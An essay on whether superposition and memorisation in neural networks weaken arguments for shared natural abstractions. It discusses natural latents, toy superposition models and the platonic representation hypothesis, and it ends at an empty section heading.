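# Does memorisation in superposition undermine the case for shared natural abstractions?

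## Shared concepts, superposition and memorisation

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world supports low-dimensional summaries that a wide range of learners, human and artificial, will learn to use. A summary is low-dimensional when it replaces very many numbers with a few. A metal gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting how the rest of the gearbox will move needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed a programme of experiments and theorems to test the claim. His interest came from AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. People care about trees, cars and other people rather than the positions of atoms, so it would help a great deal if an AI system learned the concepts of tree, car and person by itself.

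Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

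One of these claims can be true while another is false. The world might offer plenty of good summaries while learners with different senses or goals settle on different ones. Learners might also agree mainly because they face similar pressures. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both need speed in water. Networks might also share a concept that people don't have. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system for predicting how proteins fold, might discover before any human understood it. A match between two networks is therefore evidence for convergence but only weak evidence for human-compatibility.

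In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. This is close to Wentworth's convergence claim, but restricted to neural networks. Their evidence is a rise in representational alignment, a score for how similarly two systems represent the same inputs. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL have since questioned what such scores mean, according to the university's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*.

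### Why limited capacity might produce shared concepts

One of several arguments for expecting convergence is mathematical and concerns "natural latents", variables that account for all the dependence between parts of the data. Another, more common in informal discussion, is based on scarcity.

A network's capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can store in its parameters. (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists seven quantities that researchers discuss under that name, several of which concern the width of a layer.) A network is under capacity pressure when it cannot store everything that would lower its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

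A learner in that position has to save memory. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that grouping similar things does this, because the learner can store what the members share once and then store only their differences. An apple described atom by atom has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but described as an object it often needs only a few variables, such as position and momentum. Any learner in the same physical world can make the same saving, so the paper argues that learners with limited memory should end up with objects and other reusable compressions, such as arithmetic.

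Huh and colleagues also appeal to capacity, but their argument starts from abundance: larger models are more likely to reach the same solution.

The argument from scarcity is incomplete because it assumes that a network with limited capacity will save space by replacing specific details with general concepts, when the network could also let its representations overlap.

### Features and superposition

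A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

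Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature. The one they had in mind while writing was a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Using that definition would prejudge the dispute over shared concepts, because it counts a property as a feature only if it reliably recurs across networks. A looser definition leaves open whether a second network has the same features as the first.

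Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write it as

y = Az

where z lists the values of n features, y lists the activations of m neurons, and m is smaller than n. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature, so y is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its value. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap.

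The overlap has a cost. The simplest way to read a feature is to measure how far y extends along that feature's direction. If the directions a₁, …, aₙ all have length one, the reading for feature i is

aᵢ · y = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ · aⱼ) zⱼ

The first term is the true value. The sum is interference, the error that comes from other features whose directions overlap with this one.

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Every pair then has an overlap of −½. After taking the readings, the network sets negative ones to zero, an operation that engineers call a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If every feature that is present has the value 1, the results are:

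| Features present | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When three features are stored in two dimensions, a feature that is active alone can be recovered perfectly. If two are active at once, each is recovered at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out, and the activations are identical to those for an input with no features, so nothing can distinguish the two inputs from their activations.

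How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three is present on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on half of all inputs. If each is present on one input in twenty, that falls to about 0.7%. Features that are rarely present are called sparse, and sparsity keeps interference tolerable.

Shi and colleagues also calculate the error for storing two features in opposite directions along a single line. Suppose each feature is present with probability p and takes the value 1 when it is. Storing one feature exactly and always reading the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both gives an error only when both are present, so the expected squared error is 2p². This is lower than p whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 it is one tenth as large.

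Networks learn these arrangements in training, without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the networks gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

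Two terms in the loss explain the pattern. For a purely linear network, without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |aᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the directions can have any length. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the price of interference, and for a linear network that price always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing on inputs where only one feature is present. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, by about 0.31, so the network also has to subtract a small constant before applying the ReLU, which shrinks the true readings a little. Elhage and colleagues were careful about how far such results carry over from toy networks to real ones.

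Wider layers have much more room. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives conditions under which sparse features can be recovered exactly from y. If at most k of n features are present at once and their directions are random, a width of the order of k ln(n/k) is enough, as Liu and colleagues note. For 10,000 features with 10 present at a time, k ln(n/k) is about 69, so a constant multiple of 69 dimensions is enough. This guarantee assumes a fairly elaborate decoder, and reading every feature with one linear map requires a wider layer.

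In a real network, A and z are unknown. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover z by expressing each y as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each dictionary entry matches one feature of the original network, but an autoencoder can reconstruct y well even when it splits one feature across several entries.

### Memorised and general features

The features in this account need not be concepts in the ordinary sense. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) begins with language models that can recite passages of their training text word for word. A network could do this by dedicating one neuron to recognising each passage and supplying its continuation, but it would need as many neurons as passages. Superposition lets it use fewer. Since a text matches at most one of the passages at a time, the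 features that detect them are never present together and can overlap with little interference.

A memorised feature responds to only one or a few training examples. Henighan and colleagues call these data point features. A general feature recurs across many examples and helps on unseen ones. In their toy networks, small training sets produced memorised features and large training sets produced general ones. Henighan and colleagues call the theory of memorisation this suggests naive, and leave open whether it holds for real models.

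A rare feature is not necessarily memorised. Elhage and colleagues give references to Martin Luther King as an example of a sparse feature. Very few words in a body of text refer to him, but they appear in many kinds of documents, and recognising them helps the network with documents outside its training data. Some cases are mixed. Recognising a sentence that thousands of web pages quote, each in a different setting, is partly memorisation and partly generalisation. A network can also hold memorised and general features at once, as the independent researcher Adam Jermyn found in a follow-up experiment published alongside the paper.

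Superposition reduces the number of dimensions a network needs to represent memorised features. But the network's parameters must still store each feature's direction and the continuation that goes with it, and they can hold only a limited number of bits.

### What "memorised" and "different" leave open

A memorised feature is not necessarily idiosyncratic, meaning specific to one learner or one training run. Two companies that train language models on overlapping web text may both end up with a model that can recite the Gettysburg Address. The feature that detects the Address is memorised, but both models have it. General features can also be idiosyncratic in content. A network trained on sonar recordings may have features that help on every new recording but that no network trained on photographs shares.

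Shared memorisation is still poor support for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The two models have a feature for the Address because both training sets contain it, and a third model trained without the Address would lack that feature. The angle of a gear is a better candidate for a natural abstraction because it is useful to any learner that has to predict how gearboxes behave, whichever gearboxes it has seen.

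The other mistake is to infer that two networks represent different features because they use different directions. A network's feature content is the set of features it represents, and its feature arrangement is the set of directions those features occupy. Suppose two networks each represent cats, cars, dogs and trees in a plane. The first puts cats opposite cars and dogs opposite trees, while the second puts cats opposite dogs and cars opposite trees. Both can recover any one of the four features perfectly when it appears alone, so their content is the same. But if we compare activations, pictures of a cat and a car look like opposites in the first network and unrelated in the second.

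Liu and colleagues prove that several standard alignment scores depend on how networks arrange their features as well as on which features they have. In their simulations, two networks with identical features could score lower than two that shared only some of their features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports a matching result from toy models, where scores typically rose once sparse autoencoders had separated the overlapping features. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that two networks have different concepts.

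The way a network arranges its features can still cause errors. If both networks are shown a cat sitting on a car, the two features cancel in the first network, while the second detects both correctly. Liu and colleagues count it as a real difference between systems when one can separate two features and the other cannot. The distinction between content and arrangement is clearest when features rarely occur together.

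The argument from scarcity was that a network without room for every particular must learn general concepts, and that other learners will learn the same ones. Superposition lets the network keep many of the particulars instead, with some interference between them. If that interference does little harm, it is unclear whether limited capacity still gives a reason to expect shared concepts.

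## The argument that good predictors share summary variables

The mathematical argument for convergence concerns two agents who make the same predictions, and its theorems don't involve limited memory. Two models can agree on every prediction and still work quite differently inside, a difficulty the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), a post on LessWrong, gives an example in which Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. They would accept roughly the same odds on any bet, but nothing in Bob's network has to look like a die. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell worked out when Alice can be certain that a variable in her model is also present, in some form, in Bob's.

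### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of Alice's die. Wentworth and Lorell split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, which usually lie apart in space or time, and define two properties a latent can have.

- Mediation: a latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given M, so that P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) P(X₂ | M). Someone who knows M learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls.
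- Redundancy: a variable R is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either part alone is enough to work it out, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, as long as every patch shows some of the paint.

A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Temperature is redundant because we can measure it from either chunk. It also mediates between them, because molecular motion is so chaotic that once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help us predict the other.

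Either property is easy to satisfy alone. A complete list of the molecules in X₁ mediates, but nobody could reconstruct that list from X₂. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because when both chunks are above 20 degrees, knowing how far above one is still helps predict how far above the other is.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M.

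Once M is fixed at one of its values, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both are equal to R, so R is independent of itself. The probability that R takes a given value must then equal its own square, so it is either 0 or 1. Each value of M therefore comes with exactly one value of R. In Wentworth and Lorell's more intuitive version, anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through M, and R is something they have in common.

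A natural latent N is both redundant and a mediator. Because N is redundant, it is a function of every mediator, which makes it the smallest mediator. Because N mediates, every redundant variable is a function of it. Two natural latents over the same observations are therefore functions of each other, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The result about Alice and Bob, which Wentworth and Lorell call guaranteed translatability, assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

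The "if" half follows from the central theorem. Equal predictions matter here because Alice's latent has to be redundant under Bob's probabilities as well as her own. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that X₁ is a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Bob could therefore use either raw observation, X₁ or X₂, as his latent. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each observation alone must be enough to determine it, which is the definition of redundancy.

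Real variables rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Write H(R | M) for the average number of bits someone who knows M would still need in order to specify R. For two observations,

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given M, and ε_red is an upper limit on both H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂). If both errors are small, M almost determines R.

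Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, or the more common side, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median.

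The two medians are likely to differ only when the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The prior probability that the bias is within 0.03 of one half is about 0.06, and in that region the first median has roughly one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy conditions is approximate, and treating them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

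However, the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, because the number of heads in one predicts the number in the other well, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits. A finer summary would account for more of the shared information, but it would be harder to recover exactly from either batch.

### When the second agent memorises

Suppose Bob's latent consists of the natural latent N plus D, which holds details about X₁ and X₂ separately, such as the velocities of particular molecules. The combination still mediates between X₁ and X₂, because N accounts for everything they share and separate details about each part add no new connection between them. N is still a function of Bob's latent, because ignoring D leaves N.

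Bob doesn't need to store N as a separate item. If his latent is the raw observation X₁, he is a pure memoriser who has a complete list of molecules but no entry for temperature. Alice can still calculate the temperature from his list by averaging the molecules' kinetic energy. Wentworth and Lorell's proof relies on Bob being free to choose X₁ as his latent, so memorisation is not a counterexample to their theorem. But because the theorem holds even for a pure memoriser, it implies little about how Bob represents anything.

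Suppose a network has memorised 10,000 photographs of dogs and cats, and its latent for each photograph is the photograph's number in the training set. Either half of a photograph is enough to tell a dog from a cat, so the animal's species is redundant over the two halves. The number determines both halves, so it mediates between them. By the central theorem, species is a function of the number. But that function is a table with 10,000 entries that can't be reduced to a shorter rule. Researchers who looked inside the network for a dog feature wouldn't find one, and the table couldn't be used to classify a photograph outside the training set.

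In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) also objected to Wentworth's earlier results on the grounds that a variable can contain information without making it usable. Their extreme case is a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of X contains all the information in X, but nobody could work out X from it. Wentworth agreed and replied that his main research subject was now how abstractions are encoded. The 2025 theorems are still about what information variables contain, and Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle".

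Superposition can destroy information or make it harder to decode. When features cancel completely, as three features in a plane can, the activations are the same as for an empty input. If the difference between those inputs matters to what X₁ and X₂ share, the activations don't mediate between them and the theorem doesn't apply. More often, interference makes a simple linear readout inaccurate but preserves the information. The theorem then applies, but a researcher may need a complicated decoder to find the variable.

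The theorem also does not apply to most of what Bob has memorised. A scratch on one photograph or a telephone number that occurs once in a body of text is not redundant, because the rest of the data gives no information about it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier post, makes the same distinction using dogs. The natural latent between individual dogs summarises their general properties, separately from the details of any one dog. Two networks could therefore share N exactly and have nothing in common in D. If D makes up most of their features, the theorem allows their feature content to be mostly different.

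The theorem does cover some memorised features. Suppose the Gettysburg Address recurs throughout a body of text, and let X₁ and X₂ be the first and second halves of each document. Either half is enough to recognise the Address, so the information that it is present is redundant, and any latent that mediates between the halves must include that information. Whether a memorised item counts as redundant depends on how often it recurs and on how the agents divide the data.

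### When predictions are only nearly equal

A network that overfits, learning accidents of its training set that don't hold elsewhere, violates the assumption of equal predictions. After memorising a passage, it may assign nearly all the probability to one next word where another network spreads it over several. Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to agree exactly about X₁ and X₂ but allow them to disagree about other observations, so overfitting may undermine the theorem only when it changes predictions about those two.

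*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a case where the result fails badly without it. A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and X₂ equals X₁, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and X₂ is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Under Alice's model, the million-bit message is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. Under Bob's, X₁ and X₂ share almost no information, so an empty latent is natural to the same precision.

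A small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictors' predictions doesn't guarantee that their natural latents are similar. The divergence measures how much evidence an average observation gives for one distribution over the other. In this example it is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet the latents differ by a million bits.

This does not prove that small disagreements usually have large effects. Alice and Bob hold opposite views about whether the channel works, and the post suggests that 50 bits of divergence may be a poor definition of "close". It also considers basing the theory on one true distribution that both agents try to learn, or requiring a particular natural latent, built by resampling each part of the data given the rest. An addition to the post proves that such latents stay similar when the predictions are similar, though the bound gets worse as the number of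 variables grows.

An overfitted network is like a milder version of Bob. It may make the same predictions as a better-trained network on nearly all text, but also predict that certain passages will reappear word for word. The guarantee of translatability does not limit how much the two networks' latents can differ.

### Where compression enters

Even if Alice and Bob make the same predictions, the theorem doesn't determine which latents Bob will use. It guarantees that Alice can find N in his model, but the model might contain N as a clean variable or only raw data from which she could calculate it. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on the stronger claim that a wide range of learners will use natural latents internally.

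Wentworth and Lorell discuss this claim in their conclusion and note that it wasn't the main focus of their paper. They say one should "intuitively expect" systems that are "bandwidth-limited somewhere in that process" of prediction to "often tend to represent natural latents as intermediates". This step introduces compression into the argument, and they offer it as an intuition rather than a theorem.

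The intuition has a simple basis. Since N is a function of every mediator M, the number of bits needed to specify M is

H(M) = H(N) + H(M | N)

where H(M | N) measures the extra detail in M. Suppose that everything the learner uses to predict X₂ from X₁ must pass through a bottleneck that can carry at most C bits. If the learner's latent still mediates, it can carry at most C − H(N) bits of extra detail. With a natural latent of 5 bits and a bottleneck of 5 bits, the learner has to use N or a relabelled version of it. With a bottleneck of 8 bits, it can keep up to 3 bits of detail about particular cases, and nothing in the theorem favours dropping them.

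Bandwidth in this sense limits how much information about the current input can pass through some part of the network, whereas capacity limits how much the parameters can store. The network that numbers its 10,000 photographs needs only about 13.3 bits of bandwidth for each one, if all are equally common, so fourteen neurons that are each either on or off could carry the number. The larger demand is on capacity, because the parameters must store whatever the network needs to recognise 10,000 separate photographs. A network can therefore have a fairly narrow layer and still memorise a great deal if its parameters have room.

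Species takes only one bit per photograph, so a sufficiently tight bottleneck would still favour it over the number. The intuition is sound when bandwidth is really scarce. Superposition makes it harder to judge from a layer's width whether bandwidth is scarce, because it lets a network use capacity that would go unused with one neuron per feature.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue, without relying on compression, that a system that has to reason reliably when individual inputs are missing or misleading will tend to track information available from several inputs. A natural latent contains all the information that is redundant across the observations. If a learner sometimes sees only X₁ and sometimes only X₂, a feature that depends on a peculiarity of X₁ is useless when it sees only X₂. Superposition doesn't weaken this reason for learning N. But a learner with spare capacity could learn N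 and keep D as well, so the argument supports a shared core of features rather than identical feature content.

### Objections to the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their critique before the 2025 paper. By then Wentworth defined abstractions mainly through redundancy, as information that many parts of a system carry. His Telephone theorem is an earlier result, from when he defined them by distance. His slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, also use distance, describing abstraction as a summary of what is relevant "far away". The theorem, named after the children's game, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the start of the chain can't increase from one link to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. In that limit, each link passes on the remaining information perfectly.

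Critics objected, among other things, that useful concepts aren't limited to information that survives at infinite distance. The rotation of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise destroys any information about it before that information could reach another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this and later admitted that the finite-distance case was harder than he had expected. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that introduced the newer framework, presents its handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing.

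The framework needs approximation because exact natural latents hardly ever exist. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each determines exactly. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this condition to two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information measures how much information someone can extract identically from either variable alone, which corresponds to redundancy. Wyner common information measures the least information a latent must contain to make the variables conditionally independent, which corresponds to mediation. The two measures differ for most distributions, and when they differ, no exact natural latent exists.

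Even a little noise can make the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures differ widely. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. The Gács–Körner measure is then 0 bits, because no informative function of X₁ always matches a function of X₂, while the Wyner measure is about 0.99 bits. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects" for this reason. X₁ is still a good approximate natural latent, because it mediates exactly and someone who sees only X₂ lacks just 0.08 bits of it on average.

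Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. If the variables are their positions, X₁ and X₂, the side they are on is redundant information. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in their example this description contains no redundant information.

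Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because causes act locally and no sensible learner would combine the states of distant patches of space. One of the critics answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even for a large number of particles. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on some way of splitting the observations. That seems reasonable for two cameras in one room, but it is a stronger assumption when one network learns from photographs and another from text.

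For the question of shared features, the most serious objection is that the theorems leave three gaps, which Chan, Lang and Jenner listed. No theorem showed that training or evolution would select for learners with shared abstractions. Nothing showed that the redundant information in a system is low-dimensional. And the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts.

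Wentworth agreed with most of this. He had earlier described the claim about low-dimensional summaries as basically proven, but conceded that he had been overexcited. The 2025 theorems don't close these gaps, because they establish when translation is guaranteed rather than what a learner will do.

Two networks could learn the same natural latent and still have different features, because the latent doesn't come divided into separate concepts. One network might represent a gear's speed and temperature, while another represents their product and ratio. If the values are positive, each pair can be calculated from the other, so the networks hold the same information. The theorem is no reason to prefer either pair.

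Wentworth and Lorell saw the existing evidence for convergence as a reason to develop the theory. They mentioned that children learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and that Huh and colleagues found signs of common representations across models. Chan, Lang and Jenner also thought there was substantial evidence for many of Wentworth's claims, but they warned against counting the theorems as a significant part of it. They recommended experiments instead, and thought researchers studying the insides of trained networks were already making progress on whether different learners share abstractions.

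## The argument that larger models converge on one representation

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems establish what two agents could translate if they made the same predictions. The platonic representation hypothesis is about what trained networks learn, and much of the case for it comes from measurements. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events behind them correspond to the objects. The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that all good networks resemble one another, because it also requires that what they share reflects the world well.

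### Comparing two networks' neighbours

Let f(x) be the list of activations that a network produces for an input x. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so these lists can't be compared entry by entry. Huh and colleagues compare each network's kernel instead, which is the table of inner products between its representations of every pair of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Rotating all of a network's activations together doesn't change its kernel, so the kernel doesn't depend on which neurons carry which information. It does depend on how features are arranged, because the arrangement determines which features overlap.

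Their main score, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, uses only part of the kernel. For each input, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network, count the inputs that appear in both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, two networks with unrelated neighbours would score about 0.01, and two with identical neighbours would score 1.

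Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), an older score that compares the whole kernel, and found only a very weak trend. CKA takes account of how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which they thought might not matter. The trend became clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood of nearby inputs that the score considered. Their evidence therefore concerns which inputs a network treats as close more than its overall geometry. Researchers have since proposed corrections to scores of this kind.

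Their first experiment compared 78 vision models, ranging from small networks trained partly on synthetic images to very large ones. They measured ability by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. They then calculated the alignment score on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had more similar neighbours, or in their words, "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". But the models also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the strong ones alike.

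In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and language models the captions. For each pairing of a vision model with a language model, they kept the highest alignment score between any layer of one and any layer of the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it aligned with the vision models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, aligned best, but its alignment fell after further training on image classification.

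The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance, although choosing the best pair of layers raises the chance level somewhat. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. The score could come from networks that share a small core of features, or from networks that have mostly the same features but arrange them differently.

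### A case where convergence follows from the mathematics

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which different learners must converge. The world is a sequence of discrete events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. An event always gives the same picture and the same sentence, and no two events share either, so both keep all the information about the event.

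A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Suppose it scores a pair a and b by the inner product f(a) · f(b). The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is a real one, which equals

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that two nearby observations are a and b, and c is a constant. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is zero when they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. If thunder and lightning each make up 1% of observations, chance predicts that they will form 0.01% of nearby pairs. If they actually form 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the pointwise mutual information is about 2.3.

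Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, so two sentences occur together as often as the corresponding pictures. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on sentences therefore arrive at the same kernel, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the distances between representations, so every distance is the same for both learners.

This requires an f that produces the kernel exactly, and not every table of numbers has one. Huh and colleagues prove that such an f exists if the world is smooth enough, but their proof assumes that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which is false of thunder and lightning. An exact match may also need as many dimensions as there are events, and the derivation doesn't determine what a network with fewer dimensions would learn.

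The derivation does not require general features. A learner that stored a separate vector for each event would reach the same kernel as one that computed its vectors from shared properties, so memorisation does not prevent convergence on this kernel when data is unlimited. It can prevent convergence when data is limited, because a learner that fits its sample exactly will treat any pair missing from the sample as impossible, and two such learners with different samples would learn different chance patterns.

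Real observations also lose information. "A dog on a beach" describes thousands of different photographs. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment can rise only to a limit set by the information the inputs share and by each model's capacity. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed descriptions of images to various lengths. Representations of the longer descriptions aligned better with those of the vision models, as the weaker version predicts.

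Captions omit many of the details that a memorising vision model would store, and the derivation gives no reason to expect a language model to have features for them. The derivation works better for colour, which appears in both pictures and text and takes only a few variables to describe. Huh and colleagues calculated which colours tend to be close together in small photographs, and compared the result with how language models represent 20 colour words. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours to be arranged.

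### Three pressures towards convergence

To explain why real networks might converge, Huh and colleagues start from what training does. It searches a set F of functions that a network can compute for the f that minimises

average of L(f, x) over the training data + R(f)

where L is the loss on one example and R is a preference for simple functions, which may be explicit or a side effect of training. They propose that each part of this search favours convergence: more tasks and data restrict which functions have a low loss, larger models enlarge F, and R favours simple solutions.

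The capacity argument is that if there is one best representation, a larger function class F is more likely to contain it. Two large networks can both learn that representation, while two small ones may learn different approximations to it. This is nearly the reverse of the argument from scarcity, so showing that superposition lets a network use less space doesn't undermine the capacity argument.

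However, a larger function class F also contains more ways to memorise the training set, so a network that can reach the best representation may still learn something else with an equally low training loss. Huh and colleagues assume enough data, which would make memorising solutions worse than the shared optimum.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) provides some evidence that larger networks learn more similar representations. This earlier study trained groups of five networks to classify small images from different random starting points, and compared them using another similarity score, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The larger networks ended up more alike, whereas we would expect the opposite from scarcity alone. However, a wider layer also needs less superposition, and less overlap between features could raise similarity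 scores even if the features themselves stayed the same.

Any representation that is good enough for ten tasks is good enough for nine of them, so adding tasks can only reduce the number of possible solutions. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. But the remaining solutions could still be very different from one another.

Memorisation weakens the argument further. If the network that memorised 10,000 photographs of dogs and cats must also learn whether each was taken indoors, it can add one more entry for each photograph. It meets the new constraints one at a time, without learning any structure that the two tasks share. With superposition, it can do this even in a narrow layer.

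Huh and colleagues reply that, with more data, a low training loss increasingly implies a low loss on new data, which a table of memorised answers can't provide. This reply is good when the data far exceed what the network can store, but much weaker when the network can store most of its training set.

The 2018 study also compared networks that generalise with networks that could only memorise. Early layers were equally similar within both groups, but later layers were much more similar among the generalising networks. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to a generalising network. This suggests that memorisation reduces convergence, but CCA can't show whether the networks represented different features. It ignores only differences that an invertible linear transformation can remove, and there is usually no such transformation between two networks that pack the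 same features differently.

A billion-parameter network could in principle learn an elaborate representation unlike any other network's. Huh and colleagues suggest that a bias towards simple solutions prevents this, and that the bias is stronger in larger models. The other two pressures towards convergence depend on this simplicity bias whenever the training data allow both a general solution and a memorised one.

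It is also the pressure most exposed to the objection from superposition, because a solution can be complex by one measure and simple by another. A list of 10,000 cases is much longer than a rule for recognising dogs, but weight decay, a standard form of R, penalises large parameters rather than long descriptions. If superposition lets a network store the cases without large parameters or much interference, the penalty for memorising may be small. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks favour simple functions, but they don't calculate this penalty.

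*Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) summarises the evidence at the time. Networks can memorise randomly labelled data, but the dominant hypothesis was that on natural data they find an easier solution that fits instead of memorising everything. Memorising random labels is compatible with a simplicity bias because there is no simple rule to find. But a network could also learn a simple rule for most of its data and memorise the exceptions. Simplicity would then explain only a shared core of features.

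### Training on several tasks at once

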